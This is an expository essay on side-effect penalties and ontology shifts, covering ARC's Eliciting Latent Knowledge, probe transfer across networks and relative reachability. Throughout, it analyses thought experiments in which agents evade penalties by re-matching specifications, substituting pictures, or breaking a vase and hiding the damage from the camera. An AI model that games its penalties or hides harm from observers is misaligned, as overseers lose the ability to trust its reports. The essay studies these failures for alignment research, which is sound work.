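In his worked example the environment has three yes/no variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, and the agent's two sensors show $s$ and $v$. They change as follows:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The first rule gives the opposite result one time in a hundred. Otherwise the sensors usually repeat a cycle of seven readings. Two yes/no variables have only four combinations, so the agent needs a third variable to explain the cycle. Its utility is 1 whenever it correctly guesses "the environment variable that is not observed", and after training only $r$ fits this description. The agent can also overwrite its own sensor readings, but it has no reason to, because it infers $r$ from the previous reading of $s$ and would guess worse without it.

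This result partly carries over to penalties. An agent that computes its penalty from its model can't lower the expected penalty by covering its camera, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{broken} \mid \text{reading})\big] = P(\text{broken})$$

The estimate the agent makes without looking equals the average over everything the camera might have shown. Unlike Hibbard's guesser, this agent has no reason to look unless the reading could change what it does.

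Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that the match may change as the agent learns. In his own example, adding a third sensor that shows $r$ would be enough to break the match. The variable would behave exactly as before, but "the environment variable that is not observed" would no longer describe anything. Hibbard's agent may then fail, or keep learning in search of a match. If a penalty relied on the specification, the agent could meanwhile carry on with its task without that penalty.

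Repeated matching also gives the agent a way to escape the penalty. If the specification of a vase mentions two handles and the program searches again after each update, an agent can remove one handle, wait for the next update, and then break the rest without penalty because the object no longer matches. Arbital calls for an analysis showing that an agent would treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its future actions can't change. Freezing the match when the designers first check it would help prevent this kind of escape, but it would also preserve a wrong match.

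### Taking the variable to be the cause of labelled data

Designers who can't describe the inside of a diamond could collect pictures labeled "diamond" and define diamond as whatever causes those pictures in the agent's model. This method is attractive for a vase, since its owner can photograph it but probably can't describe it in terms that suit every future model.

However, a photograph of a vase depends on the lamp, the light entering the lens and the person who decided to take it, as well as on the vase. If the program picks the light entering the lens as the protected variable, the agent can smash the vase without penalty by putting a cardboard picture in its place. Photographs from different rooms and cameras would rule out a particular lamp or lens, but not a cause that every labelled photograph shares, such as the labeller's judgement that it shows a vase.

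Arbital adds a stranger difficulty, called "Christiano's hack". If an agent is advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligences, one of them could simulate many agents with the same sensor data. The most probable cause of that data would then be whatever the superintelligence chose. This is a remote worry for a household robot, whose designers would face more immediate problems with lamps and lenses.

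When several candidates remain, the preferred approach in the Arbital article is for the agent to ask its programmers. But the agent then has to identify its programmers in the new model, which is another case of the same problem. According to the article, developers should be able to avoid some of the difficulty in practice if they can read through each update quickly enough, or if most updates leave certain levels of the model unchanged.

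### The vault and its two reporters

A neural network doesn't come with a list of categories, so developers would have to train something to read it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what could go wrong with such training. The three researchers worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. ARC's announcement of the report, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map an AI's model of the world to a human's.

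Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A neural network, the *predictor*, takes in a camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted video they would approve. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or put a screen in front of the camera while the predicted video still looks perfect.

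The predictor's internal calculations must reflect the screen in some way, or the predictor couldn't predict what the camera will show. The researchers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can be sure of the answer.

To see what the reporter might learn, suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two quite different reporters fit the training cases:

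- The **direct translator** computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It checks each point in space for the diamond and converts the position into "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The **human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them.

If the diamond is gone and a screen hides its absence, the direct translator's answer is "no" and the human simulator's is "yes". In training, people can always tell what happened, so the two reporters give the same answer in every case. Let $x_i$ be the training cases, $y_i$ the people's labels and $\ell$ the cost of a wrong answer. The training loss of a reporter $R$ is

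$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss depends only on the reporter's answers to the $x_i$, so both reporters have the same loss however many correctly labeled cases the developers collect. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss. For example, if they overlook the damage in 5 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator disagrees with those five labels, while the human simulator reproduces all 1,000.

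Christiano and colleagues worry most about networks whose internal calculations don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. For such a network, the direct translator may exist but have no short description. They think the mismatch between the two sets of variables is unlikely to resemble new physics.

### A penalty that covers only visible damage

A side-effect penalty based on the human simulator applies only to damage that an observer would notice. The robot from the earlier example gets 10 for delivering a box, loses 1 per step, and has a penalty of 12 for breaking the vase. Suppose its owner can't follow its motor commands and judges the vase by the camera. The robot can now break the vase and spend two more steps propping up the pieces so that they look whole.

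| Route | Steps | Task reward | Total with the direct translator | Total with the human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase, leaving the shards | 4 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| Through the vase, then propping up the pieces | 6 | 4 | −8 | 4 |
| Around the vase | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the direct translator, the robot goes around the vase, but with the human simulator it breaks the vase and hides the damage, and it would do so whenever hiding the damage takes fewer than four steps. In one respect this is worse than losing the penalty, because a robot with no penalty would take the shortest route and leave the shards on the floor, where the owner would find them.

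The old model can also serve as the observer. After an update, developers might run the old and new models on the same recordings and train a reporter on the new model to reproduce the old variable for broken vases. This gives them as many labels as they like. But each label records what the old model inferred from the sensors, so a reporter that simulates the old model fits all of them. Developers could get the same effect without any training by keeping the old model and feeding it the new model's predicted video. A penalty based on either method should work about as well as before on the plans that the agent used to consider. But the new model may let the agent find other plans, including ones whose damage the old model can't detect.

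### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that would work whatever the predictor is like inside, and they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. They first consider collecting better data. A person could operate the vault, try to fool others who are watching, and then label what really happened. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, the operator might think of three and exploit one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred still fits every label, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand.

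This still seems worth doing for a penalty. Staff could break a vase, hide the pieces and supply the correct label, which would at least remove the reward for tricks people can think of.

AI assistants could help the labellers understand more, but Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may uncover facts about the world more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people. Their most ambitious proposal is to search for the change to people's own model of the world that would most improve people's predictions. The labellers could then face an ontological crisis of their own, because the best model might have no variable for diamond, and people who adopted it would have no obvious way to label anything except the video.

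Data alone doesn't separate the reporters, so the researchers also consider adding a term to the training loss that depends on how the reporter works. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a collection of competition proposals.

| What the extra term favours | Why it might select the direct translator | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reporters | The human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but the model of a person stays the same size |
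| Fast reporters | The predictor has already done most of the translator's work | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training cases |
| Reporters that use early steps of the predictor's calculation | The translator doesn't need the finished video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Reporters that work with few other predictors | The human simulator works with any predictor that produces video | A human simulator can check for its own predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
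| Consistent answers across similar cases | The human simulator treats each case separately | A reporter may learn to pass the consistency checks |
| Answers that vary between situations that look alike | The human simulator gives them all the same answer | A reporter can vary its answers at random |

Relying on early steps can fail when a careful robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict people's belief will therefore answer "yes" too early.

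Side-effect penalties are a relatively favourable case for simple reporters. A penalty on vases needs the answer to only one question, so the translator needs only one definition, while a simulator still needs much of the person's model. Christiano and colleagues point out that even one definition could be very long if the predictor is large enough. They constructed all of these failures as thought experiments, which don't establish which reporter an ordinary network would learn. Christiano put the chance that a method exists for the worst case at about 50%.

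### ARC's work since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon turned from the reporter's answers to the reasons for the predictor's predictions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. By late 2022, ARC was trying to locate structure inside a model by searching for the reason for particular correlations in the model's output. It used a small example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The structures to find were gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid.

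This resembles defining diamond as the cause of its pictures, but the explanation has to cover how the predictor calculates them. In ordinary recordings, the predicted video shows a whole vase because a whole vase reflects light into the lens. The program would flag a plan if its predicted video shows a whole vase for a different reason, such as a photograph taped over the lens. The developers would not have to find a variable for the vase, and after an update they could look for a new explanation of the same recordings. Because the method would detect a change of mechanism rather than damage itself, it might also flag a plan that only replaces the camera.

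The idea has proved hard to make precise. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, says that mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. ARC now works mainly on estimating how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on samples. In *returning to arc* (2026), its executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still expects that explanations of a network's behaviour would help developers write training objectives in terms of the causes of what they observe, but ARC has spent little time on this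 recently.

The 2026 account also gives a reason to doubt that developers could always find a protected variable by searching a finished model. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, searching them for the vase would be hopeless, even if the network predicted vases perfectly. ARC's plan is to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble anything, so this is a worst case. Still, it suggests that developers should keep a record of how a new model developed as well as its final weights.

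### Would a general method have to know what people value?

There is also an informal argument against any fully automatic method. Suppose an algorithm takes a new model and some easy cases that people have labelled, and returns a detector for the answer "the object is unharmed". The algorithm comes with two guarantees:

- **Safety.** The detector never gives the answer "unharmed" for an object that has come to harm, though it may miss objects that are fine.
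- **Generalisation.** It gives the answer "unharmed" for at least one case outside the easy set.

The safety guarantee means the new answer is correct, so the developers can add that case to the easy set, train another model and run the algorithm again. As long as they keep finding models with suitable internal calculations, the process can stop only when the easy set contains every case. A small collection of obvious labels would then be enough to answer every question about harm, including unfamiliar ones.

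This conclusion is hard to accept because the labels seem to contain too little information. Suppose people labelled only objects that a robot had dropped or left alone, and the robot now considers coating a glass vase and an antique violin in clear lacquer. The vase would be fine, but the violin might lose its tone. Nothing in the labels distinguishes the two, so an algorithm that always answered correctly would need information about why people want violins. Unless the algorithm got that information from somewhere else, it can't have both guarantees.

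One reply is that a detector need not separate harmed from unharmed in every case. It could answer the easy cases and some difficult but clear ones, and return "ambiguous" for the rest. The agent could then choose plans that keep the object clearly safe. Christiano and colleagues similarly restrict their problem to questions that have an unambiguous answer and that the predictor already has enough information to answer. A defender of the argument can respond that recognising an ambiguous case also depends on what people value. For example, the detector would have to treat lacquering the violin as ambiguous but moving it to another shelf as harmless.

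The reply is stronger for penalties than for goals. A detector that wrongly returns "ambiguous" makes the agent give up only some harmless plans, because it can always leave the object alone. An agent that has to produce something can't fall back on inaction as easily. The repeated procedure also assumes that a suitable model exists for each larger set of cases, which becomes less plausible as the set grows to include cases where "harm" has no settled meaning. If there are infinitely many cases, adding a few in each round might never cover them all. The argument gives a reason to distrust a method that claims to be both perfectly safe and fully general, but it doesn't rule out a narrower method that protects vases.

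### Learning the term again

If the commenter on Arbital is right that an agent could relearn a term the way it first learned it, much of the search for the protected variable is unnecessary. The commenter thought it even more likely that the agent's beliefs about the word would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. Six months later, the commenter still considered this a serious concern and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way. The commenter accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a problem.

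Whether developers can relearn a penalty that came from human feedback depends first on what data they kept. Saisubramanian and colleagues' box-pushing robot learned its penalty from labels attached to states of its model, such as pushing the box on a certain type of surface. If the developers stored only those labeled states, they can't use them with a new model that has no surface types. If they also stored video of each push, they can run the new model on the video and fit the penalty again.

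The new fit may still differ from the old one, because the labels determined the penalty only in combination with the old model's limited vocabulary. In the old pond model, people had labelled both possible states, so exactly one function fitted the labels. The new model has eight states, and the training ponds cover only four of them, which leaves four without labels and

$$2^4 = 16$$

functions that fit. Half of the sixteen penalise the fast plan and half don't. The same learning process, given the same feedback, can therefore return a different penalty after the update without any fault in the process.

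Limited feedback can also favour the human simulator. If people judged the ponds by looking at them, the rule "a person would call this pond clean" fits their labels at least as well as any chemical definition. A more capable model is more likely to contain the information needed to predict these judgements, so relearning the protected variable from the same labels could make the penalty less reliable as the model improves.

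Relearning therefore spares developers from translating by hand, but they still face the ordinary problem of generalising from too few labels. One more label, for a pond with high oxygen, high nutrients and today's water level, would reduce the sixteen functions to eight, all of which give the same result for the fast plan. The labeller would have to test the water or watch the fish, because the surface might look the same either way.

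## Do concept detectors survive changes to real neural networks?

Relearning a protected variable requires new labels after every update, so developers would avoid a good deal of work if they could keep their existing detector. In a neural network, the detector is often a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a concept from the network's internal activations. If $h$ is the vector of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes the score $w \cdot h + b$. Developers could use the probe in place of $f_i$ in the penalty, for example by subtracting 12 from a robot's reward whenever the score for "the vase is broken" rises above zero. But they fitted $w$ to one network, and further training can change what the activations represent.

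Most recent experiments on this use language models, and their concepts are truth, sentiment and harmful requests rather than vases.

### Further training of the same network

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models. The training data were 450 labelled prompts in which alarming words occur in both harmful and harmless requests, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. He then applied each probe unchanged to two models derived from its base model: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on text written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

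The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. The probes had AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on their base models, and moving them to a successor changed the AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On 1,974 prompts from another benchmark, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The probes lost almost nothing even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. If only the turn mattered, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two classes after a turn of $\theta$, which is 87% for 30°. On the reasoning models the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than expected from the angles. The angle alone is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, because a probe's score depends only on the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, and some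 of the turning probably took place in directions that don't affect the score.

AUC can miss changes that would weaken a penalty, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update lowered every score by 3, the AUC would stay the same, but a broken vase that used to score 2 would now score −1, and the robot could break vases without penalty. Tsatsos found that thresholds were less stable than rankings. At the default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them on the reasoning models.

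### Single features before and after training

Designers might prefer to attach a penalty to one named feature. A *sparse autoencoder* supplies candidates by rewriting each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Earlier tests of whether a dictionary still works after the model is trained further gave mixed results. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat version. For a small Gemma model, the base version's dictionary reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly.

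Individual features can change while the dictionary seems to fit about as well as before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed dictionary through reinforcement learning. The overlap between the active features and the original ones fell from 1.0 to 0.716, while the share of variance the dictionary failed to explain rose only from 0.521 to 0.539. The dictionary missed about half the variance to begin with, so it may not be very precise. The change was largest in the layers near the output.

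Image models can change far more. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, which matches images with text. After ordinary fine-tuning on a classification task, only 19% of the original features remained, and the old dictionary reconstructed the activations worse than a vector of zeros would have.

Developers could retrain the dictionary after each update, but this may not repair a penalty on one feature. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) put two small language models through five rounds of training on text written by the previous round's model. They also trained a control series on real text for the same number of steps. The original dictionary fitted the synthetic series worse with each round, and retraining the dictionary largely closed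 the gap with the control. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, probes using all the features also recovered, but those using only the few most relevant features did not. Results for the larger model, Gemma-2-2B, varied by layer and measure. The change was harsher than most updates, since Pythia's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, ended at 2.13 times that of the control.

Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified linear dictionary. Let the columns of $W$ be perpendicular feature directions of length one, and let $Q$ be any rotation. The dictionary $W' = WQ$ reconstructs activations exactly as well as $W$, because

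$$W'W'^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

But the feature strengths change from $z$ to $Q^{\top}z$. Suppose the first feature stands for a broken vase and the second for a wet floor, and the penalty is 12 times the first. After a rotation of 45°, either event can give the first feature a strength of 0.71, so the robot loses 8.5 for either one. A new linear probe over both features could separate the two events again, but the developers would need labels to fit it.

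Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call this kind of change *representational drift*. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines it as lasting change in how a network represents a task without any change in performance. Drift complicates a side-effect penalty because developers who monitor only task performance would not notice it.

One option is to try to prevent drift during training. Morelli and colleagues penalise a network for activating features that were inactive for the same image before fine-tuning. Because their dictionary always activates a fixed number of features, a network that adds none also drops none. This resembles a side-effect penalty on the network's own representation, and they report accuracy that matches or exceeds earlier methods on several test sets. However, Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational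 drift*, trained networks on a sequence of image or cognitive tasks and found that the networks learned later tasks less well when an old representation was held in place. Coarse distinctions between classes persisted even when it wasn't, but the difference between a broken vase and an intact one seems more like a fine distinction within a class. Neither experiment involved an agent that had to plan, so they don't show how much a planning model would drift.

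### Moving to a different network

A probe from one network can't read another directly, because the activation vectors may have different lengths and their coordinates have no common meaning. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connected three language models from different families with linear maps. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through both the old network $A$ and the new network $B$, and fitted a map that predicts $A$'s activations from $B$'s:

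$$h_A \approx M h_B + c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w \cdot h_A \approx (M^{\top}w)\cdot h_B + w \cdot c$$

The vector $M^{\top}w$ is then a probe for $B$. None of the texts needed a label for the concept.

The concepts were truthfulness and positive sentiment. Probes that Sadeghi and Becker fitted directly in each model had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the AUC above chance (0.5). That loss could matter a great deal to a penalty. Suppose a vase probe with an AUC of 0.97 keeps 85% of the part above chance, which lowers its AUC to 0.90. If the scores for whole and broken vases follow bell curves of equal width, and the designers set the threshold to catch 95% of breakages, the share of whole vases that trigger the penalty rises from about 16% to about 43%.

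They also carried *steering vectors*, which are directions that developers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. These kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. A penalty only needs to read a variable, so the probes' higher figures are the relevant ones. Even inside one network, the best probe for truthfulness was a weak steering vector. It changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the two class averages did, when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A developer who tests a vase detector by pushing the network's activations along $w$ could therefore reject a good detector.

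A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two networks at once, with a separate vector for each feature in each network. If a feature's vector is near zero in one network, researchers count that feature as exclusive to the other. Developers might hope to look up the protected feature and see whether the new network has it. However, crosscoders can be wrong in both directions:

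- *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the standard training objective favours shared features, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both networks at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports many "shared" features whose vectors in two independently trained networks were almost perpendicular. That isn't conclusive, since independently trained networks have no common coordinates, but it does mean the label "shared" needs checking.
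- *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) gives reasons why a crosscoder can class a feature as exclusive to a chat model when it is also present in the base model. A developer might then conclude that a protected variable had vanished when it hadn't.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), reports the closest experiment to replacing an agent's world model. Their world models predict how a simulated scene will change after an action, and each uses a different image encoder to supply its input. Li and colleagues trained small adapters to connect the first three layers of one model to the last three of another, then let a planner use the combined model. The six combinations succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials in a maze task and 0% to 64% in a task with a wall.

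The order of the halves made a large difference. In the task with the wall, joining the first half of a model built on the encoder SigLIP to the second half of one built on MAE gave a 50% success rate, but the reverse order never succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE model's weaker planning in that task, since an adapter can't supply information that the first half doesn't provide. Yet the MAE model had succeeded more than half the time on its own, so two models that each performed adequately didn't necessarily work when their halves were joined.

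### Moving to a more capable network

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried detectors from small language models to larger ones in the same family. They fitted maps between the models in both directions and trained the maps to undo each other. Across eight yes/no classification tasks, a probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model did about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. Probes built from a few sparse features lost more accuracy. Most still beat probes built from random features, and retraining them with labels from the larger model restored nearly all of their accuracy.

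Transfer works much better for some concepts than for others, which the averages don't show. Chen and colleagues also used 100 pairs of examples per language to make steering vectors that change the language of a model's answers, then moved them from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. For some languages the vector worked almost as well as one made in the larger model, and for others it hardly worked at all. Features that respond to meaning also tended to transfer either well or badly, while features that respond to sentence structure transferred more consistently. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that steering vectors from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models had mostly similar effects in an 8-billion-parameter one.

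"The vase is broken" is a feature of meaning, so its detector will probably survive either largely intact or hardly at all, and a designer can't tell which from an average over many concepts. A carried detector reads the large network through a map into the small network's activations, so it can use no more independent directions than the small network has. It may therefore miss distinctions that only the large network represents.

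### Facts or appearances?

A probe can survive an update and still track what people would believe instead of what happened, like the human simulator in the vault example. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) was an early test of whether probes can track the truth instead. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) combines sparse features with causal tests, and reports finding the model's hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where its output was incorrect or evasive.

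These results are encouraging because a network's activations can contain a correct answer that its output lacks. However, a wrong output is a different problem from a supervisor who can't tell what happened. To test whether a probe is a human simulator, researchers need cases that would fool a competent observer, and they need to keep those cases out of the probe's training data.

Tsatsos's second set of prompts comes fairly close, because it includes requests that only sound harmful. On the first set, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best classifier using only the prompt's words. On the second, the gap was 0.03 to 0.20. Together with the many false alarms, this suggests that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. But the second set's labels are one benchmark's moderation decisions, so some of the disagreement could be due to the labels.

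Carrying a probe between networks can add a version of the same fault. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps by ridge regression, which chooses $M$ to minimise the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries. Fitting $M$ and then applying $w$ gives exactly the probe that developers would get by regressing the old probe's score on the new activations. The carried probe is therefore a new probe trained on the old probe's scores, so it can learn the old model's mistakes about propped-up vases, just as a reporter trained to reproduce the old model's variable can. If the data contain no such scenes, the carried probe may or may not catch hidden breakages. It would catch them if the new network represented them along the same direction as visible ones.

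### What similarity between networks measures

According to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design or training data. This is similar in spirit to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If a strong enough form of the Platonic hypothesis were true, developers could expect most detectors to transfer.

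The main evidence comes from running the same inputs through two networks, finding each input's $k$ nearest neighbours by activation in each network, and measuring how much the two lists overlap. Another common measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares the two networks' whole patterns of similarity between inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus about what networks converge to.

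The scores are hard to interpret. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenged the idea that networks converge globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises its results: large networks can get inflated scores partly because of their size and because researchers compare many layers. Correcting for this largely removes the upward trend in CKA, but agreement about neighbours still grows with scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so part of the similarity must come from the networks' design.

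Even a near-perfect score would say little about one vase. Suppose a network represents 100 independent variables of equal variance, one of which is whether the vase is broken, and a second network has an identical representation except that this variable is missing. With the linear form of CKA, the score is

$$\frac{99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{99}} = \sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$$

If the vase rarely breaks, the variable has a smaller variance and the score is even closer to 1.

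Morelli and colleagues observed something like this in CLIP. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two gentler methods:

| Training method | CKA with the original network | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% |
| Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning | 0.83 | 43% |
| Penalising any change in the activations | 1.00 | 67% |

With the last method, the CKA rounds to a perfect score, but a third of the features are gone. Some of these losses may be trivial, because the dictionary keeps only the strongest features for each image and a small change can push one below the cutoff. Even so, a penalty on that feature would drop to zero.

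### An experiment on the penalty itself

None of these experiments attached a side-effect penalty to a detector, changed the network, and then let an agent plan under the carried penalty. They also required different amounts of new labelling and put very little pressure on the detectors.

| Experiment | Labels behind the detector | New labels after the change | Did anything optimise against it? |
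|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | 450 prompts | None | No |
| Sadeghi and Becker | For sentiment, 2,000 reviews, half of them held back for testing | None for the map, but labels helped choose one setting of the probe | No |
| Chen and colleagues, probes | Eight labelled datasets | None in one version, retraining in another | No |
| Gupte and colleagues | None for the dictionary | New labels for the probes in every round | No |
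| Morelli and colleagues | None for the dictionary | None | No, though one method trained the network to keep the dictionary's features |
| Li and colleagues | No detector | None | A planner searched for actions using the joined model |

The last column matters most for a penalty, because an agent that compares many plans tends to choose one whose damage the detector misses.

A direct test could use world models like those of Li and colleagues in a simulated room, where the simulator records whether the vase is whole. Researchers would fit a probe for broken vases to one world model, subtract 12 from the reward when the probe detects a breakage, and confirm that the robot goes around the vase. They would then replace the model with a further-trained version, with one built on a different encoder, and with a larger one. For each replacement, the robot would plan under several versions of the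 penalty:

- no penalty at all;
- the old probe, either unchanged or carried through a map that needs no labels;
- a probe refitted with 10, 100 or 1,000 labelled scenes;
- the simulator's own record of the vase, as the best possible detector.

The researchers would count the vases that actually broke and the tasks the robot completed. They need both numbers because a probe that detects breakages everywhere would also keep the vases safe, by stopping the robot from doing anything.

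They should also vary how hard the robot searches. Li and colleagues' planner tries 50 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 1,500 per decision. If breakages became more common as the number of sequences rose from 1 to 50 to 1,500, the search would be finding plans whose breakages the probe misses. Some plans should let the robot hide a breakage by propping up the pieces, and the data for the probe and the map should include no such scenes. If the carried penalty prevented open breakages but not hidden ones, the probe would be tracking what the camera shows. If it prevented neither kind but a refitted probe prevented open breakages, the new model would still contain the variable, and the developers' method of carrying the probe over would be at fault.

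## Do penalties that name no protected variable avoid the problem?

Most of the penalties so far require someone to identify a variable, by writing $f_i$, labelling pictures or training a probe, but relative reachability and attainable utility preservation don't. They compare what an agent could still do after an action with what it could have done otherwise, and a program can make that comparison in any world model that predicts the results of actions. Neither formula refers to a particular object such as a vase, so an update to the model can't remove something the formula refers to. The penalty still depends on how the model divides the world into states, so it can change when that division changes, without causing a missing-variable error.

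### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r = 1$, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability, over all states, compared with the baseline $s'_t$:

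$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It would give every irreversible act the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases would be penalized no more than breaking one. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent must push a box aside and can't restore the exact starting state whichever way it pushes. The agent pushed the box into a corner under the simpler measure, but under relative reachability it pushed the box somewhere it could be moved again, because a box stuck in a corner puts more states out of reach.

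Suppose a room has a vase, whole or broken, and a door that the robot can open and close. That makes four states. Breaking the vase makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. As before, the robot earns 6 by going straight through the vase and 2 by going around it. The penalty's scale $\beta$ is 12. The table shows the result under four world models of the same room.

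| World model | States lost | Penalty | Total for breaking the vase | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole or broken | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Goes around |
| Nine arrangements of shards, which the robot can turn into one another | 2 of 20 | 0.1 | 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 | Breaks it |
| Nine places where a whole vase can stand | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 6 − 10.8 = −4.8 | Goes around |
| Door only | 0 of 2 | 0 | 6 | Breaks it |

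If the robot can move freely among $a$ states with a whole vase and, after breaking it, among $b$ states with a broken one, the penalty for breaking it is $a/(a+b)$. Adding a lamp that the robot can switch on and off doubles both numbers and leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty shrinks when a new model describes the broken vase in more detail than the whole one, which seems likely if the update improves predictions about fragments.

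The penalty also depends on what the model predicts about the shards. If they stay where they fall, and the robot could have produced any of the nine arrangements by choosing how to hit the vase, then after breaking it the robot can reach only 2 of the 20 states. The penalty is then 0.9 instead of 0.1.

An agent may also have to relearn reachability after an update. Krakovna and colleagues' agents began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and corrected this as they saw transitions. An agent that started over with the twenty-state model would at first get a penalty of 1/20 for any change, whether it broke the vase or opened the door.

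Relative reachability gives the same protection to any two objects that behave alike. Its protection therefore can't shift from the heirloom to the junk beside it, as a translated penalty's can, but it also can't protect the heirloom more than the junk.

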